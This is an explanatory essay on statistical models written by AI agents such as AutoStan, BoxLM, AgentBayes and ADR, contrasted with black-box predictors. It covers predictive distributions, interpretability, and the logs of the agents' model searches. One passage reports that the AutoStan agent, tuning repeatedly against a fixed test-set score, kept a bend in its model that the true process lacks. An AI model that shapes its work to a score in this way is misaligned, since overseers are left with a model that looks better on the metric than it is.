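# Readable statistical models built by AI agents compared with black-box predictive distributions

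## What does it mean for a statistical model to expose its assumptions?

A statistical model is a mathematical description of how a set of data could have arisen. Someone predicting crop yields from rainfall might assume that yield rises in a straight line with rain, and that individual fields scatter around the line by similar amounts. Until recently, a person had to choose such assumptions and write them down. Language-model agents, which are AI systems that write code, run it and act on the results, can now do both. Other AI systems, called black boxes, take in the data and return probabilities for the next value, but their assumptions aren't written in a formula that anyone can inspect.

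*AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) compares complete statistical models written by an AI agent with TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tabular data. The paper argues that the agent's model "exposes every assumption", along with a measure of how uncertain each one is, while TabPFN gives "a predictive distribution but no explanation". Whether that contrast is correct depends on what counts as an assumption and what counts as exposing it.

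### One dataset, three assumptions

Dürr's main test case has one predictor x and one response y, and he generated the data himself, so the true distribution is known. The centre of the response follows the curve 2 sin(1.2x) + 0.3x, a wave on a gentle upward slope. The noise around the curve has a standard deviation of 0.3 + 0.8 exp(−½((x − 3)/1.5)²), which is 1.1 at x = 3 and falls towards 0.3 on either side. He then shifted about 6% of the training observations up or down by 10 to 15 units to create outliers. The larger version has 500 training points and 200 test points, with no outliers in the test set.

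Anyone who models these data has to choose a mean function, a variance function and a treatment of outliers. The mean function, mu(x), is the formula for the centre of the response at each x. The variance function describes how the spread changes with x, and statisticians often write it as a standard deviation, sigma(x). Leaving one of these choices unstated still means assuming something about it. Ordinary linear regression, for example, assumes that the mean is a straight line, the spread is constant and extreme observations are almost impossible.

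A contamination mixture is one explicit way to deal with outliers. It treats a share pi of the observations as coming from a much wider distribution:

p(y | x) = (1 − pi) Normal(y; mu(x), sigma(x)) + pi Normal(y; mu(x), s)

Here s is a large standard deviation, such as 10. Dürr made his outliers a little differently. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 puts more than a third of its values within 5 units of the curve, but practically none of his shifted points lie that close. A reader can spot this discrepancy because the formula is visible. A model exposes an assumption, even a false one, when a person can point to the part of the model that contains it, see what it implies and replace it.

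### From likelihood to prediction

The likelihood, p(y | x, theta), is the part of a model that gives the distribution of the response y for particular values of the input x and the parameters theta. For a straight line with normal noise, theta consists of an intercept a, a slope b and a standard deviation sigma, and the likelihood is Normal(y; a + bx, sigma).

The prior, p(theta), describes the parameters before the data come in. An analyst who expects outliers to be rare might choose a prior for pi that puts most of its probability below 20%. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the likelihood of each observation to give the posterior:

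p(theta | data) ∝ p(theta) × p(y₁ | x₁, theta) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, theta)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose that someone could mark the outliers by hand and found 30 among the 500 points. Starting from a prior that makes every value of pi equally plausible, the posterior for pi has a mean of 6.2%, and the range from about 4.5% to 8% holds 90% of its probability. That range is a 90% credible interval.

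Few realistic models have posteriors that can be worked out on paper. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead produces thousands of draws of theta in proportions that match the posterior. The range of the middle 90% of the draws for pi is a 90% credible interval. A probabilistic program is code that specifies the model so that software can do this sampling. In the language Stan, the line `y ~ normal(a + b * x, sigma);` specifies the likelihood of the straight-line model.

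Prediction needs one more step. The predictive distribution for a new response averages the likelihood over the posterior:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, theta) p(theta | data) d theta

A Bayesian model predicts by averaging the predictions from every possible setting of its parameters, weighting each by the posterior probability of that setting. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, contrast this with standard frequentist practice, which plugs a single estimate of the parameters into the model. Averaging carries the uncertainty about the parameters into the prediction.

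It also removes theta, so the left side of the equation contains only y, x and the data. Leaving outliers aside, the variance of the prediction at any x is the posterior average of sigma(x)² plus the posterior variance of mu(x). At x = 3 the true noise variance is 1.21. A predictive variance of 1.21 could come from a noise variance of 1.21 around a curve whose position is certain, or from a noise variance of 1.00 plus 0.21 of uncertainty about where the curve lies. More data would reduce the uncertainty about the curve but not the noise, and the predictive distribution contains only the total of the two.

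Negative log predictive density, or NLPD, is the usual score for such distributions. It averages minus the logarithm of the density that a method gave to each of N held-out responses:

NLPD = −(1/N) × [log p(y₁ | x₁, data) + … + log p(y_N | x_N, data)]

With MCMC, each density in the brackets is the likelihood averaged over the draws. A lower NLPD is better. A normal prediction with a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.92 if the response is at the centre and 5.42 if it is three standard deviations away. An improvement of 0.1 means about 10% more density on a typical held-out point. No distribution has a lower expected NLPD than the true one, so the score penalises overconfidence as well as vagueness. The score depends only on the predictive distribution, so two models with the same predictions get the same score even if their formulas differ.

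### Two kinds of noise behind one prediction

Two different assumptions can lead to the same prediction. Suppose an analyst already knows the mean function and subtracts it, leaving only noise around zero.

In the shared-variance model, the noise is normal and all observations have the same unknown variance v. The prior for v is an inverse-gamma(2, 2) distribution, with density 4v⁻³ exp(−2/v) and a mean of 2. In the heavy-tailed model, each observation independently follows a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and scale 1. This distribution is bell-shaped like the normal but puts far more probability a long way from the centre, so extreme values are a routine part of the noise.

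To predict a single observation, the shared-variance model has to average over v:

p(y) = ∫ Normal(y; 0, √v) × 4v⁻³ exp(−2/v) dv = (3/8)(1 + y²/4)^(−5/2)

The right-hand side is the density of the Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. The two models give the same predictive distribution for the first observation, so no score based only on that prediction can distinguish them.

The two models differ in how they predict the next observation. If the observations share a variance v, then given the first value y₁, the second follows a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and a squared scale of (4 + y₁²)/5. *On the Conditional Distribution of the Multivariate t Distribution* (Ding, 2016) gives a short proof of the general result. A large first value is evidence that v is large, so the prediction widens. In the heavy-tailed model, a large first value is just an unusual draw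 and doesn't change the next prediction.

| | Shared-variance model | Heavy-tailed model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range for the first value | ±2.13 | ±2.13 |
| 90% range for the second, after a first value of 0 | ±1.80 | ±2.13 |
| 90% range for the second, after a first value of 5 | ±4.85 | ±2.13 |
| Chance of a value beyond ±10, after 500 values with a mean square of 2 | less than 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 1,800 |

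The two models already differ in their joint prediction, the distribution over both values before either is observed. A pair of 5s has about nine times as much density under the shared-variance model as under the heavy-tailed one, while a 5 and a 0 have about 2.4 times as much under the heavy-tailed model. The difference grows as data accumulate. After n observations, the shared-variance prediction has 4 + n degrees of freedom, so its tails get thinner and it approaches a normal distribution with a well-determined variance. The other model's tails stay heavy because they describe the noise itself rather than the analyst's uncertainty.

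In data like Dürr's, thirty outliers among 500 points would raise a single shared standard deviation to about 3 at every x, though the true standard deviation never exceeds 1.1. The heavy-tailed model can accommodate the same outliers while widening its predictions much less elsewhere.

Even specialists have missed this distinction. In 1976 the econometrician Arnold Zellner proposed a regression model in which all the errors together form one draw from a multivariate Student-t distribution, and later researchers took this as a sign that standard methods tolerate heavy tails. Breusch, Robertson and Welsh (1997), in *The emperor's new clothes*, showed that the model's empirical implications are exactly those of the normal model. The errors share one random scale, and a dataset supplies only one draw of it, so the data cannot show that the scale was random. A reader who finds the word "student"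 in a program therefore still has to check whether each observation gets its own scale or all of them share one.

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with two coins. One is fair, and the other either always lands heads or always lands tails, with even odds as to which. For a single flip, both give a 0.5 probability of heads, but the probability of two heads in a row is 0.25 with the fair coin and 0.5 with the other. The paper's experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond toy cases. After tuning, seven neural network methods had almost the same error on single predictions of simulated data (0.122 to 0.130 on the paper's measure), but their errors on ten predictions at once ranged from 0.947 to 1.375. This matters in practice when decisions build on one another. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) shows that accurate single predictions are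 not enough for choosing well, even in simple problems of that kind.

In Fortini and Petrone's account, the statistician Bruno de Finetti treated parameters as just a tool for getting from past observations to future ones. His representation theorem concerns sequences in which the order of the observations carries no information. For such a sequence, the full set of predictive distributions, one for each possible history of data, determines both the model and a unique prior. The assumptions can therefore be recovered from the full set, but a user normally gets a single predictive distribution from a single dataset, which is not enough to determine them.

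### What "interpretable" can mean

Dürr calls his agent's models "fully interpretable". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers used "interpretability" for several distinct ideas, and he argued that anyone who calls a model interpretable should specify which one they mean. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies his categories to decision trees and to short formulas that software finds by search.

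Simulatability means a person can take in the whole model at once and work through the calculation from input to prediction in reasonable time. For a contamination mixture, a person can do this with a pocket calculator for any one setting of theta, but not for the full Bayesian prediction, which averages that calculation over thousands of MCMC draws.

Decomposability means that each part of a model has its own meaning. The outlier share pi and the frequency of a sine wave in the mean function both do. The coefficients of a cubic polynomial for log sigma(x) are harder to interpret individually, although a plot of the resulting curve is easy to understand. Lipton warns that the obvious reading of a coefficient may be wrong. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

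Lipton also lists algorithmic transparency, which means understanding the procedure that fits the model. An agent's work is only partly transparent in this sense, because statisticians have a well-developed theory of MCMC but nobody has a comparable theory of why a language model tried one formula and not another.

Post-hoc explanation is a different approach, in which someone leaves the model unchanged and explains it afterwards in words, in pictures or by pointing to similar cases. It works for black boxes, but the explanation may be plausible and false. Readable models can also have this problem. Dürr suggests that users who cannot read Stan could ask the agent to describe the model's assumptions in plain language. That description would also be a post-hoc explanation, though somebody else could check it against the code.

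Decomposability comes closest of these senses to what exposing assumptions requires, because a person can object to the assumption of constant variance without reproducing a prediction by hand.

### Breiman, Rudin and the argument over black boxes

The dispute is older than language models. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two groups. Data modellers assume a particular random process generated the data, then estimate its parameters. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians were data modellers and thought this had harmed the field.

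Breiman's central complaint, which applies directly to readable models, was that conclusions from a fitted model "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". If the model imitates nature badly, the conclusions may be wrong however clearly the analyst states them. Standard checks offer limited protection. In a simulated problem with seven dimensions, Breiman found that the usual tests did not reject a straight-line model until the departure from linearity was extreme. Many different models may also fit about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a regression. Many of the resulting models typically come within 1% of the lowest error, and each leads to a different conclusion about which variables matter.

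Breiman also believed that accuracy usually demands complexity. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called this trade-off a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful variables. She argued that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start, because an after-the-fact explanation cannot match a black box everywhere. If it did, it could replace the black box. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that an approximation can imitate a tool's outputs while using different inputs, so ProPublica's model was not evidence of what COMPAS computes.

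Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues against Breiman using his own observation that many models can predict about equally well. When they do, some of them are probably simple. This is a good reason to look for a readable model, but not a reason to believe the one found, because other readable models would have predicted about as well.

Rudin and the Bayesians also ask for somewhat different things. Rudin calls a model interpretable if a person can follow its computation, and she does not require it to describe how the data arose. A Bayesian model of the kind in *AutoStan* meets her standard and also describes how the data arose, which is why *Interpretable Machine Learning (2021)* suggests that most of applied Bayesian statistics might count as interpretable machine learning. The formulas in such a model are claims about the world, so they can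 be false even when everybody understands them.

Black boxes also make assumptions about the data. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) points out that the algorithmic culture starts from a data model too, in which the response equals some function of the inputs plus an error. TabPFN also has a prior, and its developers trained it on synthetic datasets to approximate the predictive integral (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, *TabPFN*, 2025). But a black box doesn't give its user a statement of the assumptions behind the prediction for a particular dataset.

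### When no person chose the model

A statistician who builds a model by hand sees its assumptions before anyone else reads the code, and can defend or withdraw them. When an agent builds the model, the first person to see its assumptions may be whoever reads the finished program.

Readable assumptions matter more because of what the agent is told to optimize. Lipton observed that people ask for interpretability when a learning system's formal objective doesn't capture the real consequences of using it. Dürr let the agent change anything about the model, with NLPD on a fixed test set as the only metric. In one experiment, he generated data from 15 groups, each with its own straight line. The agent eventually added a bend to the lines at x = 0 and kept it when NLPD fell from 1.284 to 1.274. The process that generated the data had no bend, and Dürr attributes the agent's addition to repeated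 tuning against the same test points.

A human analyst could make the same mistake, and Breiman thought many did. But an analyst who adds a bend at zero usually has some idea of what might cause it, and a colleague can ask about it. Here, the agent added the bend because it improved the score. The bend is visible in the Stan code, so someone who knows the subject could question it if they read the code.

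## How does an automated system arrive at a readable model?

Most automated modelling systems roughly follow a loop of proposing a model, fitting it to the data, scoring the fit and using the result to propose another. The agent that bent its lines at x = 0 had by then tried nine changes to its first model, and it tried three more before stopping. The assumptions in the final model depend on which formulas the system could write and how it chose among them.

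### A grammar for curves

Researchers at Cambridge and MIT automated this kind of search before language models could write code. Their program, the Automatic Statistician, chose a model for a time series and produced a report about it in English. *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search* (Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues, 2013) introduced the search, and *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models* (Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2014) added the report.

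The models are Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole curves. A formula called a kernel gives the covariance between the heights of the curve at any two inputs, x and x′. The squared exponential kernel (SE), for example, is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

Here s sets how far the curves swing. The covariance is high when x and x′ are much closer than the length ℓ, so the curves are smooth. A periodic kernel (PER) gives curves that repeat, a linear kernel (LIN) gives straight lines, and a white noise kernel (WN) gives independent scatter. Adding two kernels gives the sum of two independent curves. Multiplying a kernel by LIN makes the amplitude of its curve change linearly with x. A few kernels, combined by addition and multiplication, form a grammar that can generate an unlimited number of models.

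Duvenaud and colleagues' program starts by fitting each basic kernel on its own. It takes the one with the best score and generates new candidates by adding a basic kernel to any part of the expression, multiplying any part by a basic kernel, or swapping one basic kernel for another. With four basic kernels, the expression SE + PER produces 30 candidates, some of them equivalent. The program scores these and expands the best one in the same way. Because it follows only the best candidate at each stage, it can miss a good model whose intermediate steps score badly.

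A full Bayesian score would average over all values of the kernel's parameters, such as ℓ. The program instead finds the best-fitting values and uses an approximation called the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 log p(data | kernel) + m log n

where m is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. Lower is better. With 12 years of monthly data, each additional parameter adds about 5 to the BIC, so it has to raise the log likelihood by about 2.5 to be worth including. The kernel parameters stay at their best-fitting values, a method that *Scaling up the Automatic Statistician* (2017) calls type II maximum likelihood. The uncertainty bands in the reports therefore treat those parameters as known.

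To produce the English text, Lloyd and colleagues' program multiplies out the winning expression into a sum of products and describes each product separately. One kernel in the product supplies a noun, such as "periodic function", and the others supply modifiers. For monthly totals of international airline passengers, the search chose LIN + SE × PER × LIN + SE + WN × LIN, which has four components:

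| Kernel product | Description in the report |
|---|---|
| LIN | A linearly increasing function |
| SE × PER × LIN | An approximately periodic function with a one-year period and a linearly increasing amplitude |
| SE | A smooth function |
| WN × LIN | Uncorrelated noise with linearly increasing standard deviation |

The last line is a variance function in words.

Lloyd and colleagues also altered the grammar to make its output easier to describe, removing a kernel that could put a long-term trend and short-term variation into the same component. They tested a version of the search that penalised models with many components more heavily. When this more readable version and the unrestricted search predicted the final tenth of 13 time series, the unrestricted search had the lower error on seven, the readable version had the lower error on five, and they tied on one.

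A grammar also determines which patterns the search can find. The 2013 version couldn't describe a curve whose behavior changes at a particular date, so it couldn't represent the years from 1645 to 1715, when sunspots almost disappeared and the sun's output barely varied. After Lloyd and colleagues added changepoints, the program found a constant level from 1643 to 1716 and a cycle of 10.8 years outside that period. But every expression in the grammar still implies normally distributed noise, so the program could never arrive at a contamination mixture for data like Dürr's.

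### A proposer and a critic

In *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) replaced the hand-built grammar with a general programming language. Their system, BoxLM, uses a language model to write probabilistic programs in PyMC, a Python library for Bayesian modelling. It is named after Box's loop, a cycle associated with George Box in which statisticians build, fit and criticise a model.

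The main experiments had three rounds, each of which began with GPT-4 proposing eight programs. Its prompt contained the data, a description of them, the best earlier programs and written feedback. GPT-4 also had to reflect on the data, state its hypotheses and add code comments linking the formulas to those hypotheses. PyMC then fitted the programs by MCMC, which worked for 70 to 78% of them, depending on the language model and on whether it received the data as text or as plots. A second language model, the critic, received the data and the better programs, along with the programs' scores and the means and variances of their predictions, and wrote feedback for the next round.

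The score was the expected log predictive density (ELPD), estimated by leave-one-out cross-validation. It is the sum of the log densities the model assigns to each observation when fitted to all the others, so higher is better. Dividing it by the number of observations and reversing the sign gives a leave-one-out version of NLPD.

Li and colleagues compared BoxLM with models from posteriordb, a public collection of datasets and expert-written Bayesian programs. They used four datasets, along with variants that replaced the observations with simulated ones or removed all descriptions and meaningful column names. BoxLM matched the expert-written program on nine of the 12 versions.

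BoxLM's failures show how a language model's background knowledge influences the assumptions it chooses. One dataset contains 40 annual counts of peregrine falcons in the French Jura, where the population fell and then recovered. Given labels identifying the numbers as animal counts, BoxLM chose a logistic growth curve, a standard model in ecology that cannot fall and then rise. It scored −173.1, against −142.2 for the expert, or about 0.77 lower per observation. On simulated peregrine data, removing the labels raised its score from −179.1 to −136.4, because it switched to a fourth-degree polynomial. The labels helped with the surgical dataset, which records deaths after heart surgery on babies in 12 hospitals. On simulated surgical data without labels, BoxLM treated the problem as a regression rather than as a set of related hospitals and scored −63.7, against −39.8 for the expert.

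The code can also show where an assumption came from. BoxLM modeled the ages and lengths of 27 dugongs (sea cows) with a standard formula for animal growth and a prior that limited adult length to between 0 and 3. According to a comment in the code, the bound came from the observed data, so the same measurements influenced both the prior and the posterior. A reader who notices the comment can replace the prior with one based on other knowledge of dugongs.

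Li and colleagues also gave BoxLM a predator-prey model that contained a small neural network and, in one version of the task, asked in plain words for a result that an ecologist could interpret. With that request, BoxLM used the network to adjust the time a predator needs to handle each prey animal, a quantity ecologists already study. Without it, BoxLM kept the network as an unexplained correction to the equations and changed its scale.

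### AutoStan's loop

For AutoStan, Dürr used a single coding agent, two text files and a scoring script, with no separate proposer and critic. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets its models edit files and run commands.

One file contains about 56 lines of instructions, which are the same for every dataset. Following them, the agent reads the dataset description and the log of earlier attempts, inspects the training data, edits the Stan model, runs the scoring script and decides whether to keep the change. The file also lists strategies to consider, including other likelihoods such as the Student-t. The other file describes the dataset. For the outlier data, it contains the column names "predictor" and "response", the number of observations and the technical details needed to run Stan, with no hint of the wave, the changing noise or the outliers.

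The agent can rewrite the whole Stan file, as long as the program outputs the log density of each test response, which the scoring script needs to calculate NLPD. File permissions let the agent run this script but prevent it from reading the script or the test data. Each score still reveals a little about the test set, so repeated tuning could lead the agent to add the bend.

After each run, the agent receives two kinds of feedback. NLPD measures whether the change improved the predictions. The sampler's diagnostics can indicate what is wrong with the model:

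- R-hat compares the variation between separate MCMC chains with the variation within them. It is close to 1 when the chains agree.
- The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the correlated draws MCMC produces.
- Divergences are numerical failures in the sampler, often a sign that it has missed part of the posterior.

The agent stops after three attempts in a row without improvement, or after 20 attempts in total. It logs each attempt, noting the change and the reason for it, then writes a final report. Fitting can be slow. For the 500-point dataset, Dürr drew 30,000 samples per chain to make the score more precise, and some attempts took about 50 minutes on a laptop.

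### From 2.16 to 1.23

The 500-point dataset is the one described earlier, with a wave, extra noise near x = 3 and about 6% outliers. After its first model, the agent tried 14 changes and kept eight:

| Attempt | NLPD | What the agent added | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.159 | Starting model: straight line, normal noise | |
| 1 | 1.318 | Cubic mean and Student-t noise | 0.841 |
| 2 | 1.306 | Wave of fixed frequency plus a slope, in place of the cubic | 0.012 |
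| 4 | 1.295 | log sigma(x) linear in x | 0.011 |
| 5 | 1.285 | log sigma(x) quadratic in x | 0.010 |
| 7 | 1.284 | Frequency of the wave estimated from the data | 0.001 |
| 8 | 1.264 | Contamination mixture in place of Student-t noise | 0.021 |
| 9 | 1.233 | Outlier standard deviation fixed at 10 | 0.031 |
| 11 | 1.226 | log sigma(x) cubic in x | 0.007 |

The first change accounts for 90% of the total improvement. Dürr calls it the discovery of outlier robustness, but the instruction file had suggested Student-t noise. The same file asked for a simple starting model, which made a large first gain more likely. The agent also changed the mean and the noise together, so the score doesn't show how much each contributed.

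How the agent found the wave is stronger evidence of discovery, because neither file mentions a wave. The agent began with a frequency of π/3, or about 1.05, which makes the wave repeat every 6 units. When it estimated the frequency from the data, it got a value close to the true frequency of 1.2, which makes the wave repeat every 5.2 units. This improved NLPD by only 0.001, a gain of 0.2 in total log density across the 200 test points, so a slightly different test set could easily have led the agent to reject the correct frequency.

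The agent chose the cubic formula for the noise by an even smaller margin. In attempt 12, it replaced the cubic with a sine-based curve, but went back after NLPD rose by 0.0006, or 0.12 in total over the test set. The true noise profile is neither curve, and that tiny difference is the only reason for a reader of the finished program to prefer the cubic.

The diagnostics mattered most for the mixture. A mixture's formula need not specify which of its two distributions describes the outliers, so different MCMC chains can assign the outliers to different distributions, a problem called label switching. The agent first estimated the outlier standard deviation, then inspected the data and fixed the value at 10, which improved the score. When it tried estimating the value again with a new prior, R-hat rose to 1.52 and NLPD to 1.353, so it restored the fixed value. The resulting posterior was usable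 but included no uncertainty about the outliers' spread.

Further search could not have completely closed the 0.081 gap between the agent's best model and the true mean and noise functions, which would score 1.144 on the test set. The test set contains no outliers. A model that learns a 6% outlier rate from the training data gives ordinary points about 6% less density, which worsens its score by roughly −log(0.94), or 0.06, per point. This explains about three quarters of the gap.

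### The same process with 68 observations

Dürr's smaller dataset comes from the same process but has 68 training points and 30 test points. The agent kept three changes to its starting model, which had an NLPD of 2.248. A quadratic mean with Student-t noise lowered NLPD to 1.502. A cubic mean, with log sigma(x) linear in x, lowered it to 1.156, and a contamination mixture lowered it to 1.124. The final model has neither the sinusoidal mean nor the cubic variance profile found in the run on the larger dataset.

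Dürr says they are missing because the sample is too small to identify them. That is plausible, but the run provides only weak evidence for it. The agent tried a mean made of sines and cosines, and later a cubic with sin(x) added, and both made the score worse. The log contains no attempt to estimate the frequency, which is how the agent had found the correct wave in the larger dataset. The agent also didn't try a cubic variance profile. Its one attempt at a quadratic profile also changed the mean to a fourth-degree polynomial, so either change could have caused the poor result.

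A reader would therefore see a cubic mean in the finished model, and would have to check the log to learn that the agent tried waves twice, with each attempt judged on 30 points, before giving up on them.

Some searches need hardly any steps. On a dataset of 20 groups with eight training observations each, the agent's first model already had the right structure, and all three changes it tried made the score worse. In an early test with football results, Dürr hid the names of the teams and columns. From the 18 units, the small whole numbers and the pairings, the agent inferred that the data came from a sport and wrote a standard model with attack and defence ratings for each team.

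### Looking at the data first

*AgentBayes*, by Farhang, Erickson and colleagues, gives data inspection a larger role and divides the work between two language-model agents. The Interactor explores the data by running Python code and making plots, then writes a short report. The Modeler uses the report to plan several different models, writes them in Stan and fits them. The Interactor then examines the fitted models, including the failures, and writes another report.

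This division also avoids a limit of BoxLM, which puts the whole dataset in the language model's prompt along with predictions for every observation, so a large dataset won't fit. AgentBayes keeps the data in a separate workspace, and the agents pass only the reports to each other.

Farhang and colleagues compared AgentBayes with the expert models and with their own reimplementation of BoxLM on five posteriordb datasets. The scores are ELPD, so higher is better:

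| Dataset | Expert | BoxLM | AgentBayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight schools: effects of SAT coaching | −30.70 | −30.89 | −30.51 |
| Dugongs: age and length | 22.52 | 23.42 | 24.90 |
| Surgical: deaths in 12 hospitals | −40.29 | −38.97 | −38.49 |
| Peregrine: population counts | −142.19 | −152.59 | −148.23 |
| Radon: 12,573 measurements in homes | −17,020.07 | Data too large | −16,285.98 |

AgentBayes scored higher than the expert on four datasets and lower on the peregrine counts. The first three gains are small, between 0.2 and 2.4, and the comparison doesn't include standard errors. Li and colleagues counted a difference only if it exceeded four standard errors, so in their own experiments they didn't count BoxLM's lead of 2.3 on the surgical data.

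The radon result is much larger, and the Interactor found two problems in the data that help explain it. One is in the variable that records the floor where radon was measured. Most values run from 0 (the basement) to 3, but about 2% of the rows contain a 9, which the Interactor flagged as a probable special code. The expert model treats the floor as an ordinary number, so a 9 counts as nine floors above the basement. AgentBayes gave each value its own coefficient, which removed the distortion.

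The other problem concerns uranium in the ground, which the dataset records by county, so its level should be constant within each one. The Interactor found that it varied within 73 of 386 county groups. The Modeler then used separate coefficients for a county's average uranium level and for departures from that average. These were about +0.2 and −0.2, whereas the expert's single coefficient blends the two effects. Farhang and colleagues later traced the variation to an error in preparing the benchmark, which identified counties by name alone and so merged counties in different states that share a name, such as Franklin County. The error affects 28.2% of the observations.

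AgentBayes detected that uranium varied within counties and added a coefficient for that variation, but it never identified the cause. The coefficient improved the model but could puzzle a reader, because only the history of the dataset explains why the variation exists.

Farhang and colleagues attribute the radon improvement to these findings, but their test only partly supports this. Without the Interactor, the system found neither problem and scored −16,571.64. That is 286 points below the full system but 448 above the expert, so the system achieved about 60% of the improvement without the two discoveries. Removing the Interactor also lowered the score on two other scientific datasets, which supports the value of inspecting data. The searches may have ended too early, since the best model came from the last round in 71% of cases.

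### A formula with fixed numbers

Tedesco and Finazzi (2026), in *Agentic Distributional Regression*, also let an agent choose the model, but their method, ADR, doesn't produce a posterior. The agent returns a short Python program that takes the inputs x and gives a probability distribution for y. One of their examples is

`Normal(0.2 + 1.5 * x[0], exp(-1.0 + 0.3 * x[1]))`

Here x[0] and x[1] are the first two input variables. The mean rises by 1.5 for each unit of the first, and the standard deviation grows by about 35% for each unit of the second. The program shows both the mean and variance functions, but it gives each parameter as a single number, with no indication of whether 1.5 could just as well have been 1.2.

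The agent builds its program from a library of distributions that includes the normal, Student-t, skew-normal, Laplace, log-normal and gamma. It can combine up to five at a time in a mixture, with weights that depend on the inputs, and it can use separate formulas for different regions of the data. A set of rules called the output contract keeps the result short:

- The program's syntax tree may have at most 500 nodes. A syntax tree breaks code into its parts, roughly one node for each number, variable and operation.
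- The program may contain at most 80 numerical constants.
- It may not use loops or read files.

These limits apply only to the finished program. The agent has 60 minutes to explore the training data, and it chooses its own methods for fitting and comparing models. Unlike the agent in AutoStan, it receives no test-set scores, so it cannot tune its model to the test data.

A program within the size limit can still be hard to read. For a simulated problem with five inputs and two responses, the agent returned a program with 497 nodes and 53 constants, just inside the limit. Even a simple formula may not describe the true process. In another simulation, the responses followed one curve until x = 0.5 and then divided equally between two. The shortest program the agent wrote for 1,000 observations has two curves that separate at x = 0.353, so someone who took the formula literally would put the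 split in the wrong place. The error has little effect on the predictions, because at x = 0.5 the curves are still only 0.18 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.24.

The choice of language model affects which assumptions appear. Tedesco and Finazzi ran this simulation on 100 datasets of 250 observations with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5. Opus always returned a mixture. Sonnet returned a single distribution in 58 cases, missing the division into two curves. Sonnet typically stopped after two minutes, and Opus after 16. With 1,000 observations, Sonnet missed the mixture in 14 cases.

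Repeated runs can also produce different models. Tedesco and Finazzi ran Opus five times on the same data from the two-response problem, whose true distribution combines a ring with two separate clusters. Three runs recovered this structure and a fourth came close, but the fifth described the data as nested rings with no clusters.

Because of this variation, Tedesco and Finazzi treat the returned program as random even when the data are fixed. They prove that the program's estimated parameters follow an approximately normal distribution in large samples if the agent almost always chooses the same smooth model and fits it accurately. In principle, this result would provide standard errors for the numbers in the formula. But a single run cannot show whether the agent would choose the same model again, and the contract doesn't require the program to include standard errors.

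The agent returns written notes on its analysis. For data on the area burned by forest fires, its program ignores all 12 input variables and gives the same distribution for every fire. According to the notes, the agent tried the inputs separately and in combination, but they improved its cross-validated score by only about 0.005, too little to be reliable. Readers couldn't tell from the program alone whether the agent had tested the inputs.

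The systems differ in how much of this information they leave for someone who wants to check a model:

| System | Formula | Posterior draws | Written notes | Search history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic Statistician | Kernel expression | None for the kernel parameters; the report shows uncertainty bands for the curves | English report generated by fixed rules | The report covers only the final model |
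| BoxLM | PyMC program | Yes | Comments in the code and the critic's feedback | Programs and scores from each round |
| AutoStan | Stan program | Yes | A reason for each change and a final report | Log of all attempts, including rejected ones |
| AgentBayes | Stan program | Yes | The Interactor's reports | Candidate models and scores, including failed fits |
| ADR | Python program with fixed numbers | No | The agent's notes on its analysis | Partly in the notes; full transcripts published for the experiments |

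## How are the mean, variance and outlier assumptions read, and how is their uncertainty reported?

AutoStan's best model for the 500-point dataset fits in three lines:

y ~ (1 − pi) Normal(mu(x), sigma(x)) + pi Normal(mu(x), 10)

mu(x) = a sin(omega x) + b cos(omega x) + c x

log sigma(x) = s₀ + s₁x + s₂x² + s₃x³

The model has nine unknown parameters: a, b, c and omega in the mean function, four coefficients in the variance function, and the outlier share pi. A reader works out what each line of the model implies about the data and which observations would count against it. Whoever reports the model has to turn the posterior draws of these parameters into statements about the curve, the spread and the outliers.

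### What each line implies

The mean function is a single wave on a straight slope. The wave has the same amplitude, √(a² + b²), and the same period, 2π/omega, at every x. The true curve has this form, with a = 2, b = 0, c = 0.3 and omega = 1.2, so the formula can match it exactly. A long run of neighbouring observations on one side of the fitted curve would be evidence against the formula. This would happen, for example, if the waves grew taller as x increased. The formula also continues the wave forever in both directions, which no dataset can confirm.

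The logarithm in the variance function keeps the spread positive. A cubic can turn at most twice, so the spread can rise and fall but not oscillate. The true standard deviation peaks at 1.1 and levels off at 0.3 on both sides, which a cubic cannot do. Unless s₃ is exactly zero, sigma(x) approaches zero far from the data in one direction and grows without limit in the other. Someone who knows the measuring instrument could reject that at once. Within the range of the data, sigma(x) can be checked by dividing each residual (the observation minus the curve's value) by it. For ordinary points, the results should have a standard deviation of about 1 in every stretch of x.

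The code is more reliable here than a verbal description. The variance is described as "log-linear" in the caption to Dürr's plot of this model, but it is listed as a cubic in his log of attempts.

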